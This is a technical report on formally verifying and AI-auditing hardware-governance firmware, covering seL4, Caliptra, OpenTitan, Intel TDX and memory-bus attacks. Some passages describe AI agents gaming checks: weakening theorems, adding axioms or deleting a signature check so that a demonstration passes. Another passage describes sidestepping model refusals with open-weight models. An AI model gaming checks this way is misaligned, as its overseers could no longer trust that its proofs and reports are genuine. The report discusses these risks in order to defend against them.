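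Amazon assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, so its proof stops at the source code, while seL4's extends to the compiled binary. Trusting the hardware is more reasonable for Amazon than for a regulator, since Amazon keeps the servers in its own buildings and has good reason to want the engine to work. Amazon verified the locks that coordinate several processor cores in two other tools, Iris and Verus. As with VRASED, there could be errors where the separate proofs join, though nobody seems to have reported one.

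The running time is perhaps the most useful figure for rival governments. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop could check the quarter-million-line proof in half an hour. At that speed, every state that had to sign a flexHEG update could rerun a proof of this size. They would also need the source and the proofs, which Saidi says Amazon plans to make available to third parties for inspection.

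### Verified logic on a signing device

A smaller project is closer to governance firmware in size and purpose. Ledger makes hardware wallets, which store cryptocurrency keys and sign transactions. In *From Rocq to Metal* (2026), Bergeron and Gorna describe a way to run code proved correct in the Rocq proof assistant on the tiny processors inside such devices. They write each application as a single function:

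$$\text{step} : \text{State} \times \text{Event} \rightarrow \text{State} \times \text{list of Effects}$$

An event might be an incoming message or a tap on the screen, and an effect might be a reply to send. The function only describes its effects, and other code carries them out. Because the function doesn't access hardware, proving properties of it is fairly easy.

Bergeron and Gorna tried this on eight small programs and proved a property of each. Two resemble parts of a licence lock. One checks PINs, and its proof shows that a counter never rises without a PIN check, much as a computing budget should never rise without a valid licence. That took 35 lines of proof for 106 lines of program and specification. The other handles firmware updates, and its proof shows that the device never rolls back to an older version and always has a valid one to run. That took 71 lines of proof for 218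 lines of program and specification.

These proofs are short partly because they cover so little. A compiler turns the verified function into instructions for a virtual machine, a program that imitates a simple processor. The compiler and virtual machine are unverified, as is the code that reads events and performs effects. If that code restored an old copy of the device's state, the update function could accept an old version without violating its theorem. Bergeron and Gorna state these limits and leave verification of the compiler and virtual machine to future work.

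They ran a toy signing application on a real Ledger device and tested the eight programs on an emulator. Parsing a 32-byte message took 331 instructions in ordinary Rust and about 148,000 on the virtual machine. At 100 million instructions a second, the virtual machine would take 1.5 milliseconds, so parsing alone would make a chip miss the 0.9-millisecond deadline for the Hanoi landmark. A weekly licence check could easily tolerate the delay.

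### Estimating the cost of a governance core

Writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of the 20.5 went into general tools and 11 into work specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a similar kernel correct in the same way would take about six person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years and would take less than ten if the group started again.

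Suppose a governance mechanism has a core of 5,000 lines that boots the chip, checks licences, keeps the meter and signs reports. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C when the team worked out these costs, so the simplest estimate multiplies each figure by 5,000/8,700:

| Proof | seL4, person-years | 5,000-line core, person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the C code, including new tools | 20.5 | 11.8 |
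| Correctness of the C code, for a team repeating the work | 6 (estimate) | 3.4 |
| Security properties | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Binary matches the C code | 2 | 1.1 |

A team would need about seven person-years for the last three rows if it could reuse seL4's methods, and about 15 if it had to build its own tools. Klein and colleagues' figures imply a labour cost of about $139,000 a person-year, which puts the total at $1 million to $2.1 million before adjusting for inflation. Petrie and Aarne estimated that building a guarantee processor would take 12 to 44 person-years, so proof would add substantially to the total cost but wouldn't dominate it.

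Other projects give quite different ratios. *A secure and formally verified Linux KVM hypervisor*, a researcher's note on the SeKVM system, reports that SeKVM's 3,800-line core took two person-years to verify. At that rate, 5,000 lines would take 2.6 person-years. SeKVM needed about nine lines of specification and proof for each line of code. seL4 has nearly 50, but its total of 480,000 lines includes security proofs and years of further development. Bergeron and Gorna's eight programs needed about one line of proof per line of program and specification, but the proofs supported much weaker claims.

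Lines of code are a poor measure of how hard a system is to verify. A microkernel is unusually hard for its size because almost every part depends on the others. A licence checker should be more modular, so the estimate may be too high. But a governance core would consist largely of what seL4's proofs left out, including boot code and direct control of hardware. It would also need cryptography, although designers could reuse a verified library such as HACL*. If several processors on the chip update the meter at once, the proof has to cover every possible order of updates, and seL4's multicore version was still unverified in 2014.

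The estimate also assumes new code designed to be proved correct. A manufacturer with 5,000 lines of old firmware might have to rewrite much of it, or accept the narrower results that automatic checkers can produce on existing code, as in the partial verification of Intel's TDX firmware.

Running the core on seL4 could reduce the work. The kernel could keep the meter and signing key in one compartment and the unverified firmware in another, so the new proof would mostly concern the first compartment. This would require the chip to prevent direct memory access from crossing between the compartments.

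Updates require further verification work. Small optimisations to seL4 that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Reverifying the code is practical for a core that changes twice a year, but not if an urgent security fix has to wait months for a new proof.

### Proofs written by AI

The two specifications of seL4 took only seven person-months to write or set up. The proofs took much more work, and AI could help most with them. Using AI to write proofs is also less risky than using it for ordinary programming, because the proof assistant checks every step and nobody has to trust the model. Agents that only search firmware for bugs can't offer the same assurance, because bugs may remain even when a search finds none.

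Several recent systems combine a language model with Isabelle. In *IsabeLLM* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 model drafts a proof and Isabelle checks it. If a step fails, the system tries Sledgehammer, a tool that passes the step to automatic provers. If errors remain, the system sends them back to the model for another attempt. Its developers applied it to consensus, the rules by which networked computers agree on a shared record. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes a similar system that proves some lemmas Sledgehammer can't. Language models wrote all of its code, but Hou found that even the strongest models struggled to program its more complicated repair methods reliably.

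Kernel code appears to be harder. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* uses the capability-swapping theorem to show why existing models struggle with seL4. The human proof is a list of commands, each of which transforms what the previous command left to prove. A model given only the text has to predict what remains to be proved after each command, so it probably needs to run the commands in Isabelle and use the output as it goes. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) also applies language models to seL4, which suggests that researchers now consider it a realistic target.

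Models have improved since these experiments, so their failures are weak evidence about what is possible now. But even success on individual lemmas wouldn't show that a model could verify new firmware. An existing project provides a finished specification, hundreds of useful lemmas and a theorem already known to be true. For new firmware, the model would have to find invariants such as *E* + *b* ≤ *A* itself and detect when a proof fails because the code is wrong.

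A model told to make a proof pass might also do so by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient axiom or leaving a lemma marked as accepted without proof, all of which the checker permits. Bergeron and Gorna's design partly guards against this by letting reviewers set in advance the theorems that every application must prove. Rocq then checks each application against them. A regulator could do the same, provided it also searched for unproved lemmas and read every axiom.

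If AI did nine-tenths of the work in the estimate above, the proof effort would fall from seven person-years to less than one. The regulator would still have to review the specification and pay for laboratory tests of the chip. AI-written proofs would also not rule out the kinds of bugs found in seL4's boot code and hardware assumptions, unless somebody used the saved effort to extend the proofs to those parts.

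### The dispute over provably compliant hardware

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that even a superintelligent attacker can't do what is provably impossible. Formal verification had been too expensive for most systems, but they expected AI to automate it soon, and people could check the resulting proofs with simple, trusted programs. They wanted to verify physical devices as well as software. Provably compliant hardware would come with a proof that its operation meets a formal specification, so it could enforce rules on AI systems without anyone having to trust those systems.

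Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about a symbolic model of the world. To apply it to a physical device, somebody has to know that the device matches the model. Physical models are approximate, and a device can change after it is inspected. A buyer can check a proof on a computer, but has to examine the device itself, possibly repeatedly, to check that it matches the model.

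The evidence increasingly favours Tegmark and Omohundro on how much effort proofs take. seL4's developers thought they could repeat their work with less than a third of the original effort, even without AI, and a laptop can check a proof of similar size in half an hour. Easier proofs would also shorten the list of assumptions. Removing seL4's compiler from that list took about two person-years, and the developers believe that further proofs could in principle remove the assembly and boot code too.

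Dickson is right that a proof about code still rests on an unproved assumption that the hardware behaves like its model. seL4's developers say much the same about their own proofs, and the defects they have found since 2009 were all in places the proofs didn't cover. But his objection has less force for a processor in ordinary use than for a city or a human body. Engineers design a processor to behave like its logical model and test it until it does, which is why proofs about code have predicted the behaviour of real machines so well for more than 15 years.

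That record comes from machines whose owners generally wanted them to work, whereas the owner of a governed chip can use fault injection to make the hardware behave differently from the model used in the proof. Cheap proofs could make it practical to remove nearly every bug from a governance core, but that would mainly help against an owner who attacks through software.

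## Caliptra and OpenTitan: open boot firmware examined by AI agents

seL4's proofs leave out the boot code, which a governance mechanism depends on most because it checks signatures and creates the keys for the chip's reports. Most manufacturers keep their boot code secret. Caliptra and OpenTitan are roots of trust with open-source boot firmware and hardware designs, and designers could build a governance mechanism on either. In November, *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of having AI agents search both for security bugs.

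Caliptra is a small hardware block that chip makers build into larger data-centre chips. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware group that maintains it, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. Caliptra's scope includes data-centre GPUs. Nvidia contributed to the current specification but isn't listed there as a committed user. OpenTitan's main design is a separate security chip, already sold in Chromebooks.

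Caliptra's threat model includes voltage glitches and power analysis but excludes attackers who open the chip package. It leaves physical countermeasures to each chip maker, so two chips with identical Caliptra firmware could differ a lot in how well they resist a glitch.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

Caliptra's boot ROM checks the signatures on two other programs, First Mutable Code and the Runtime. It starts First Mutable Code, which then starts the Runtime. The Runtime answers more than 100 commands from the rest of the chip, and designers could add a command that signs a location challenge or reports a meter reading.

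Both projects derive their keys with the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard. Each chip has its own random secret from the factory, the Unique Device Secret. Before one program starts the next, it hashes the next program's code and mixes that hash into a secret. In simplified form, Caliptra computes

$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0,\ \text{Hash}(\text{FMC}) \,\|\, \text{state}), \qquad s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1,\ \text{Hash}(\text{Runtime}))$$

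Here *s*₀ comes from the device secret and any randomness the owner has added, FMC is First Mutable Code, and the state records, for example, whether debugging is on. The Runtime's signing key comes from *s*₂.

If the owner changes one bit of the Runtime, its hash changes, so *s*₂ changes and the Runtime gets a different signing key. First Mutable Code issues a certificate for the new key that includes the new hash. The altered Runtime can't work out the old key, because First Mutable Code never passes on *s*₁. A regulator who accepts only keys certified for approved firmware would reject the altered Runtime's reports. This doesn't protect against an owner who exploits a bug in the approved Runtime after boot.

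The device secret has stronger protection. Caliptra's hardware decrypts it at power-on, derives the next key from it and then erases it, so firmware can never read the secret. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that OpenTitan also locks its root key, and every key derived from it, inside a hardware key manager.

Such keys could also protect a stored meter count. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes sealing, which encrypts data so that only the same program, on the same device and in the same state, can decrypt it. Altered firmware then couldn't read or rewrite the count. Like the signed licence record, the sealed count would still need protection against rollback.

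Caliptra has 128 fuse bits that record the oldest acceptable firmware version. CHIPS Alliance's description of the ROM also lists a single fuse that turns off the version check. The manufacturer of a governed chip would have to make sure the owner could never set that fuse.

### DICE*, a verified implementation

Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) presented DICE*, the first formally verified implementation of DICE. Its first layer, the engine, derives a secret for the second layer, L0, which creates the signing keys and certificates. The proofs show that both layers produce the right outputs and are memory-safe. They also show that neither the order of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on a secret, which rules out the usual timing leaks.

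| Layer | F* code and proof, lines | Resulting C, lines | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 533 | 205 | 1 min 10 s |
| L0 | 24,241 | 5,051 | 11 min 9 s |

About two-thirds of the F* code for L0 deals with the format of certificates. This effort was worthwhile because if two different certificates could have the same encoding, an owner might load malicious firmware and obtain a certificate that seemed to describe an approved version. Tao and colleagues proved that two different certificates can't have the same encoding. DICE* booted slightly faster than a hand-written version on a small microcontroller, partly because it used a different signature scheme.

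The theorem about the engine covers the derivation of the secret but not the signature check on L0. It also states that access to the device secret is off when the engine finishes, which relies on a function that turns it off. On the test chip that function is empty because the chip has no separate command for this, and an unverified bootloader turns access off instead. The bootloader and the other chip-specific code total 815 lines of C and 38 of assembly. Tao and colleagues also exclude fault injection.

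### Proofs about Caliptra and OpenTitan themselves

Nobody seems to have published a proof of either project's complete boot firmware. DICE* is separate from Caliptra's code and doesn't cover the DICE Protection Environment, a newer extension that Caliptra uses to derive identities for other parts of the chip. In a 2024 talk, Mihalcea suggested this extension could benefit from formal modelling. He also asked whether current tools can produce verified code that engineers can read and maintain.

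Most of the existing formal work covers parts of the hardware. OpenTitan's engineers write assertions into the design, such as "an acknowledgement follows each request exactly two clock cycles later". Caliptra's documentation lists proofs for its elliptic-curve block, but only test overviews for many other blocks. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification for Caliptra’s RISC-V VeeR* describes testing the processor core with automatically generated programs.

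Researchers have paid particular attention to Adams Bridge, Caliptra's accelerator for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. It relies partly on masking, which splits a secret into random parts so that the chip's power consumption doesn't reveal it. According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), one group reported a power-analysis attack on the first release's signing circuits, and another researcher found that the release didn't split the signing key as masking requires.

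*Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) tries to prove that the masking is sound. The whole accelerator has 1.17 million logic cells, far too many for exact methods, so a quick first pass flags wires that might be insecure. In one module of 5,543 cells, this pass flagged 363 wires. Further analysis proved 198 of them secure against an attacker who observes one wire at a time and left 165 for an engineer to examine.

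The software may be easier to verify. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a verified Rust implementation, written by an AI agent, of the quantum-resistant signature scheme that Caliptra uses. Caliptra relies on review for the rest of its code. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) describe Caliptra's hardware design, ROM and firmware as audited under an industry scheme.

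### How Mjolnir searches

Mjolnir is a set of AI agents that look for bugs in root-of-trust code. Most of its developers worked at Google at the time, and one works on Caliptra. Except when they import a report from outside, all the agents receive a threat model of at most 90 lines, which lists what the project protects, which components it trusts and what kinds of attack to expect. A scan goes through these steps:

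1. A Project Expert agent surveys the code and writes a summary, including deliberate design choices that look like mistakes. Other agents can ask it questions later.
2. Auditor agents each examine one file and report possible bugs.
3. A Deduplicator merges reports with the same cause.
4. An Adversarial Reviewer rejects reports that the source code doesn't support.
5. Another agent writes a test that demonstrates each remaining bug and runs it with the project's own tools.
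6. The Adversarial Reviewer examines the test and its output.

A demonstration counts only if it triggers the bug in unmodified production code, through inputs that an attacker could control. Otherwise, an agent asked to show that unsigned firmware can run might delete the signature check. An automated filter therefore rejects any demonstration that changes more than test files. Rust programmers often put tests in the same file as production code, so the filter can accept a demonstration that changes both. The final review is meant to catch such cases.

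A bug can be real even if an attempt to demonstrate it fails, since the test may need hardware that isn't available. Even a successful demonstration isn't conclusive. One ran against a software stand-in for part of Caliptra's hardware, and two maintainers rejected it because the real hardware blocks the access it relied on.

### What the scans found

Maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Repeated scans of Caliptra's Runtime found 37 of these, and single scans of five other targets found 27, including three in OpenTitan's first updatable boot stage and five in its hardware design. The number of distinct bugs is probably somewhat lower, because MacDonald and colleagues count a bug again each time another scan of the Runtime finds it. By their approximate matching, 24 of the 37 amount to about 16 distinct issues.

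On the Runtime, maintainers judged between 83.3% and 100% of the findings they labelled to be real, depending on the model:

| Model | Confirmed, of those labelled | Average findings per scan | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 of 24 | 8 | $180 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10 of 12 | 22.7 | $31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 | $8 |

Without the threat model, the figure for Flash fell to 76%. The agents had begun to report documented trust conventions as authentication bypasses.

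These percentages depend on what counts as a bug. At least two maintainers labelled each of 56 findings in the wider comparison, and they agreed only about half the time, no better than chance. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug on its own, while another also counted missing countermeasures. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disagreements themselves and judged 20 to be real bugs. Without the disputed findings, Flash's score is still perfect but covers only 18 findings.

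The number of bugs the agents miss matters more for a boot ROM. To estimate this, MacDonald and colleagues scanned an older release of Caliptra's core firmware containing 34 bugs that maintainers fixed only after both Gemini models' training cutoffs. Mjolnir found 10 with Flash and 17 with Argon. The best simple agent, which had no review stages, found 7 and 12, respectively. With Flash, Mjolnir's auditors spotted 18 of the bugs, but its reviewers dismissed 8.

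The results also vary from one scan to the next. Five scans of the Runtime with Flash produced 25 issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan, 5 in two and just 3 in all five. Ecologists have a formula for estimating how many species a survey has missed from how many it saw only once or twice. Applied here, it gives

$$25 + \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{16^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 45$$

So the same model could probably report at least 20 more issues. Some may be false alarms, because maintainers did not label the findings from the last two scans.

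### Missing permission checks

Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a memory-safe language that largely prevents a program from reading or writing memory outside the data it is working on. This removes many of the bugs that attackers have traditionally used. But Rust doesn't check who is allowed to give a command. The Runtime distinguishes between privileged and unprivileged callers, and a programmer has to write the check for each restricted command. If the programmer forgets, the program still compiles and is still memory-safe. Several of Caliptra's commands lacked this check. In one case, this let unprivileged callers disrupt the chip or make it read and write memory at addresses of their choice.

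MacDonald and colleagues classify 15 of the 34 known bugs as missing authorisation, faulty authentication, faulty signature verification, or a gap between checking something and using it. Another four leave secrets in memory. A proof could catch most of these bugs, but each type requires something different from the specification or the model.

| Type of bug | Number | What a proof would need |
|---|---|---|
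| Missing authorisation | 5 | A rule about which callers may use each command |
| Faulty authentication | 4 | A rule that ties each token or measurement to the right device and state |
| Faulty signature verification | 3 | A specification taken from the cryptographic standard |
| Gap between check and use | 3 | A model in which other components can change shared memory |
| Secrets left in memory | 4 | A rule about memory the program has finished with |

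The missing permission checks are probably the easiest to catch. The specification could say that for every command *c* and caller *u*,

$$\text{Executes}(c, u) \Rightarrow \text{Public}(c) \lor \text{Privileged}(u)$$

The proof would fail at every restricted command that lacked its check. Listing the public commands is safer than listing the restricted ones. If a programmer adds a command and nobody updates a list of restricted commands, the command is open to everyone and the proof still passes. With a list of public commands, the same oversight makes the proof fail.

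One of the authentication bugs involved the signed tokens that engineers use to unlock a Caliptra chip for debugging. The firmware didn't check that a token was for that particular chip. The maintainers rated the bug as low severity, but the same omission in a licence lock would let one licence unlock every chip. The step from *A* to *I* in the earlier proof would expose this omission.

Another bug resembles the boot stage that read its image twice. Caliptra checked firmware in external memory, where it could change before Caliptra used it. Checking the rule about executed bytes would expose this bug, but only if the model allows other components to write to that memory.

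Secrets left in memory would be harder to rule out. A proof of correct output doesn't cover them, as with HACL* in VRASED, so DICE* relies on an unverified routine to clear the stack.

Both Gemini models missed ten of the bugs that maintainers had fixed without a public advisory. Most of the ten involved either hardware settings that have to survive a reset or requirements from outside standards. A proof would miss them too if whoever wrote the specification didn't know about the requirement.

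### Code written for hardware that makes mistakes

Some of OpenTitan's boot code looks pointless. After the code compares a value and takes the matching branch, it immediately compares the value again. It also represents true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0.

Both habits protect against fault injection. If a glitch makes the processor take the wrong branch, the second comparison can catch the mistake. Changing true to false takes one flipped bit when they are stored as 1 and 0, but eight specific flips when they are stored as 0x739 and 0x1d4. A fault that flips only some of those eight bits produces a value that is neither true nor false, which the program can treat as an attack.

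In a proof that assumes correct hardware, the second comparison never fails, because the first has already established the answer. The code that handles its failure is therefore unreachable, and the theorem holds with or without it. An optimising compiler might delete this code as unreachable, and even a verified compiler could do so without breaking its guarantee.

To give the extra checks a purpose, the specification has to allow for faults:

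$$\text{for every image } m \text{ and every run with at most } k \text{ faults:}\quad \text{Executes}(m) \Rightarrow \text{ValidSignature}(m)$$

With *k* = 0 this is the ordinary rule. A program with one check violates it at *k* = 1, while a program with two checks can satisfy it at *k* = 1 and still fail at *k* = 2. The number of cases grows quickly with *k*. If the boot code executes 10,000 instructions, a single fault can strike at 10,000 points, and two faults can strike at about 50 million pairs of points. The model must also specify what a fault can do. If a fault can only skip one instruction, two checks may be enough, but if it can send the processor to an arbitrary address, the processor may jump past both checks.

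*SYNFI* (2022) analyses the effects of faults on OpenTitan's design before manufacture. It argues that an open design particularly needs rigorous verification of its countermeasures, because attackers can study them too.

AI agents also struggle with this kind of code. Without guidance, they may report the second comparison as redundant or overlook a place where it is missing. The project summary given to Mjolnir's agents describes the convention, but the agents can't demonstrate a missing countermeasure because their tests can't glitch a chip. In the study of known bugs, neither model's final list included any of the seven bugs whose fixes were classed as hardening. Four of those fixes were for secrets left in memory.

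### Searching before and after manufacture

Chip makers can search their firmware for bugs before attackers do. Three root-of-trust projects already run Mjolnir on proposed changes to their code, and it examined more than 800 of them in four months. Repeated scans are cheap compared with a proof. If a scan has a one in five chance of finding a particular bug, 20 independent scans cost $3,600 with Flash and will miss the bug only about 1% of the time. But repeating the scan doesn't help if the model can't recognise the bug.

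The same agents can help the owner attack the chip. Google's Big Sleep agent has found an exploitable memory bug in SQLite, a widely used database. Systems in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA find flaws in open-source software, demonstrate them and write patches. Mjolnir's results suggest that such methods now also work on security firmware, using models that Mjolnir's developers did not modify. The models refused only 11 times in 34 scans, and an owner who wanted to avoid refusals could try running open-weight models on their own computers.

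An owner also has advantages that Mjolnir's developers lacked. He can try attacks on real chips, including those that need a glitch, and he can wait for better AI models. At least eight of the 34 known bugs were in Caliptra's ROM code, which can't be changed once a chip has left the factory. Makers of game consoles have had the same problem. On identical code, Argon found seven more bugs than Flash, so a stronger model two years later may find bugs in a ROM that passed every scan before manufacture.

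Keeping firmware secret doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers have already built agents that look for bugs in the compiled firmware of household devices. A chip maker could keep its code closed and run the agents privately, but it would lose outside reviewers like those who found flaws in Adams Bridge.

If the chip maker has proved that the ROM never runs an unsigned image, even a stronger agent would have to look for a mistake in the specification or work out when to apply a voltage glitch.

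## Intel TDX: partial verification of firmware and physical attacks beneath it

Most chip makers already have working firmware and would rather not rewrite it to make it provable. Running automatic verification tools on the existing code takes less work. Researchers have tried this on the firmware behind Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a trusted execution environment that protects a cloud customer's virtual machine from the company operating the server. The tools gave a conclusive result for a little over half of the checks. In October 2025, other researchers defeated TDX with less than $1,000 of equipment, without needing a bug in that firmware. Their attack matters for AI chips because anyone who remotely checks an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode may also be relying on TDX.

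### What the TDX Module has to check

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. TDX encrypts the memory of each protected virtual machine, or trust domain, with a key the hypervisor never has. The hypervisor still controls when to create a trust domain, how much memory it gets and when to shut it down, but it must call firmware called the TDX Module to carry out each step. The module runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It offers 77 functions to the hypervisor and 31 to the trust domains, including one that creates a report for attestation.

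Any of these requests may be hostile. A hypervisor might supply the address of memory that belongs to someone else, or try to start a trust domain that has no key yet. Governance firmware would face similar requests, since the chip's owner could send it a malformed licence or ask for a meter reading halfway through a reset.

In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues picked 22 of the 108 functions, covering every class of function and every stage in a trust domain's life. They produced 418 verification tasks from Intel's written specification and the unmodified firmware. Each task is a self-contained C program for checking one property of one function. The work took ten to twelve person-months, and they presented the results at TACAS, a verification conference, in April 2026.

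### Building a proof harness

Verification tools expect a complete program, but a firmware function makes sense only on a running chip whose registers and tables already hold data. A proof harness is extra code that supplies this setting. One of the 22 functions sets up a trust domain's encryption key. The hypervisor gives it the address of a page of memory that describes the trust domain, and certain bits of that address must be zero. To check that the function rejects an address that breaks this rule, a harness does the following:

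1. It creates the data that the function will read, and lets each value be anything at all.
2. It assumes that at least one of the forbidden bits is not zero.
3. It calls the real function.
4. It asserts that the function returned the error code for an invalid input.
5. It clears away the data.

The tool then searches for a combination of values that makes the assertion false. If it proves that none exists, the function rejects every such address in every state the harness allows.

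Some combinations of values can't occur on a real chip, so Beyer and colleagues wrote rules that limit the tool to valid states. If the rules are too strict, the tool ignores states that an attacker could bring about. If they contradict each other, no state satisfies them and every assertion passes. One safeguard against contradictions is to have the tool find a run that reaches the function call. In about 30% of these checks, no tool could find one. All of those checks involved rules about every entry in a large table, which the harness had to enforce with a slow loop.

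The tools also lack a model of what Intel's special processor instructions do. Beyer and colleagues replaced each instruction with a stand-in that can return any value and change anything the instruction is allowed to write to. The stand-in's possible behaviors include what the real instruction does, so a proof that holds for all of them also holds for the real chip. Engineers rarely had to make a stand-in more precise to remove a false alarm.

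Such a crude stand-in works well for invalid inputs, because the function should reject them before the hardware's output matters. It isn't enough to prove that an attestation report is correct, because an instruction that might return anything might return a wrong report. That proof would require an accurate model of the instruction that creates the report.

### What the tools solved

Between them, the six tools solved 245 of the 418 tasks, or 59%. KLEE, which follows a program's paths using symbols in place of input values, solved 237. CBMC, a bounded checker, solved 117. Three tools solved none, including the overall winner of the 2025 software verification competition.

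Many of the failures came more from how the tools handled C code than from their logic. Firmware often treats the same bytes both as a single number and as several separate fields, and some tools couldn't parse the C code for this. Some also mishandled instructions about how to lay out data in memory, which is more dangerous because the tool may silently give a wrong answer. The tools also didn't recognise firmware's own versions of standard routines, such as copying memory.

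Some of these problems look fixable. No tool could solve one task within an hour, but removing code irrelevant to the question cut the time to seconds. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026), Intel's own account of the work, reports that several toolmakers are fixing the parsing faults and that the annual competition now has a category for firmware.

Some tasks only test whether a function can ever return a particular code, and a tool solves these by finding an example, so a solved task isn't always a proof of safety. Success also varied a lot by function. The tools solved all 13 tasks for one of the functions that configure keys, but only 5 of the 10 for the function that creates attestation reports.

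If effort grew in proportion to the number of functions, covering all 108 would take four to five person-years, or less if later harnesses reused earlier ones. That is somewhat less than the seven person-years estimated earlier for a full proof of a 5,000-line governance core, but the result would be much weaker.

### Rejecting bad requests and keeping secrets

The study concentrated on what happens when a request is invalid. For a function *f*, the typical rule is

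$$\text{for every state } s \text{ and input } x:\quad \text{Invalid}(x, s) \Rightarrow f(x, s) \text{ returns the right error}$$

A module could satisfy this rule for all 108 functions and still be insecure. For example, when the hypervisor makes a valid request to take back some memory, the module could return a page that still contains a customer's data. This wouldn't violate the rule, which doesn't apply to valid requests.

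To show that trust domains keep their secrets, engineers have to compare pairs of runs:

$$s_1 \approx s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Obs}(s_1) = \text{Obs}(s_2)$$

Here the two starting states differ only in a trust domain's secret data, and Obs is everything the hypervisor can observe afterwards. Beyer and colleagues left such properties for later, along with properties of several trust domains running at once, because the tools aren't ready for them. They checked that functions leave certain registers unchanged, but no available tool could check the same for the module's larger data structures.

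Checking functions separately also misses mistakes in how they work together. To set up a trust domain, the hypervisor has to create it, configure its key, add pages for its control data and initialise it, in that order. Huang describes a project with Princeton University that covers eight such sequences, involving 25 functions. The researchers prove that each function meets a short contract, then use the contract in place of the code. The tool then has to prove that the earlier functions in a sequence establish whatever a later one assumes about its starting state. VRASED's designers made this kind of connection partly by hand.

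The tools completed all eight sequences, each of which exceeded a two-hour limit without the contracts. The next step, which Huang lists as work in progress, is to cover several processor cores using the module at once. This happens routinely on a server, and one core may change a table just after another has checked it.

### Expert reviews, Arm and AMD

Intel has also relied on expert reviews. Google published a review of TDX in 2023. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) reports that it identified 81 possible avenues of attack, confirmed 10 security flaws and led to five changes that strengthened the code's defences. Microsoft and Intel jointly reviewed a later version in 2024. Reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule about, and Google's reviewers also examined the software that loads the module, which the verification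 study took as given. But reviewers can't try every input, and Beyer and colleagues describe such reviews as expensive and laborious.

Researchers have gone further with Arm's equivalent of the TDX Module, the Realm Management Monitor. According to Beyer and colleagues, one team verified an early prototype in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, which took a lot of manual work. Another applied Cbmc and Esbmc, a similar tool, to the reference implementation. That team had a machine-readable specification, so it could generate the conditions for each function automatically. Beyer and colleagues had to work from Intel's documents and interpret the ambiguous parts. A regulator that wanted several companies to implement the same licence check could save them much of this effort by publishing the rules in machine-readable form.

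AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) relies on the processor's hardware and a separate security processor, with no counterpart to the TDX Module. Weerasena and colleagues modeled SEV from AMD's specification and checked the model for confidentiality, integrity and availability. This can expose design mistakes, but it would miss bugs that are only in the security processor's firmware.

Outsiders can't do for Nvidia's GPUs what Beyer and colleagues did for Intel TDX. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) identifies the kernel module, which runs on the host computer, as the only open-source part of the GPU's confidential computing system.

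### Attacks on the memory bus

A processor has little memory of its own. It keeps most data in separate memory modules, connected by a set of wires called the memory bus, so a trusted execution environment encrypts the data before sending it out. On current server processors this encryption is deterministic. If *K* is the key, *a* the address and *m* the data, the bus carries

$$C = E_K(a, m)$$

and writing the same data to the same address always gives the same *C*. Someone watching the bus can't decrypt *C* directly but can see when a value repeats. If a secret determines which of a few known values a program writes, those repeats can reveal the secret.

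Intel's older SGX enclaves on personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption on every write, but they supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel wanted to support up to a terabyte on servers, so it gave up that protection.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker watching the memory bus could learn a program's secrets from the addresses it used. Later researchers cite about $170,000 as the price of such a set-up. In autumn 2025, three groups of results showed that attackers could watch the bus for much less. Each of the 2025 attacks uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

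| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | Attestation keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracted |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Exposed on Intel's chips |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Extracted from Intel's chips |

DDR5 is the newer generation of memory, and SEV-SNP is a recent version of AMD's SEV. The figures for WireTap come from SecurityWeek (2025). Those for Battering RAM come from SecurityWeek and the researchers' university, KU Leuven (2025), which says the device costs under 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the third attack in *TEE.fail* and say that hobbyists could carry it out with second-hand equipment. An engineer whose company uses these systems reports in a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the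 state of permissionless TEEs*, that WireTap took under 45 minutes to extract a key and TEE.fail took about 15.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory bus. They break the assumption that encrypted memory traffic reveals nothing useful. The processor and its firmware keep working as designed, so every property that Beyer and colleagues checked could still hold while the secret leaks.

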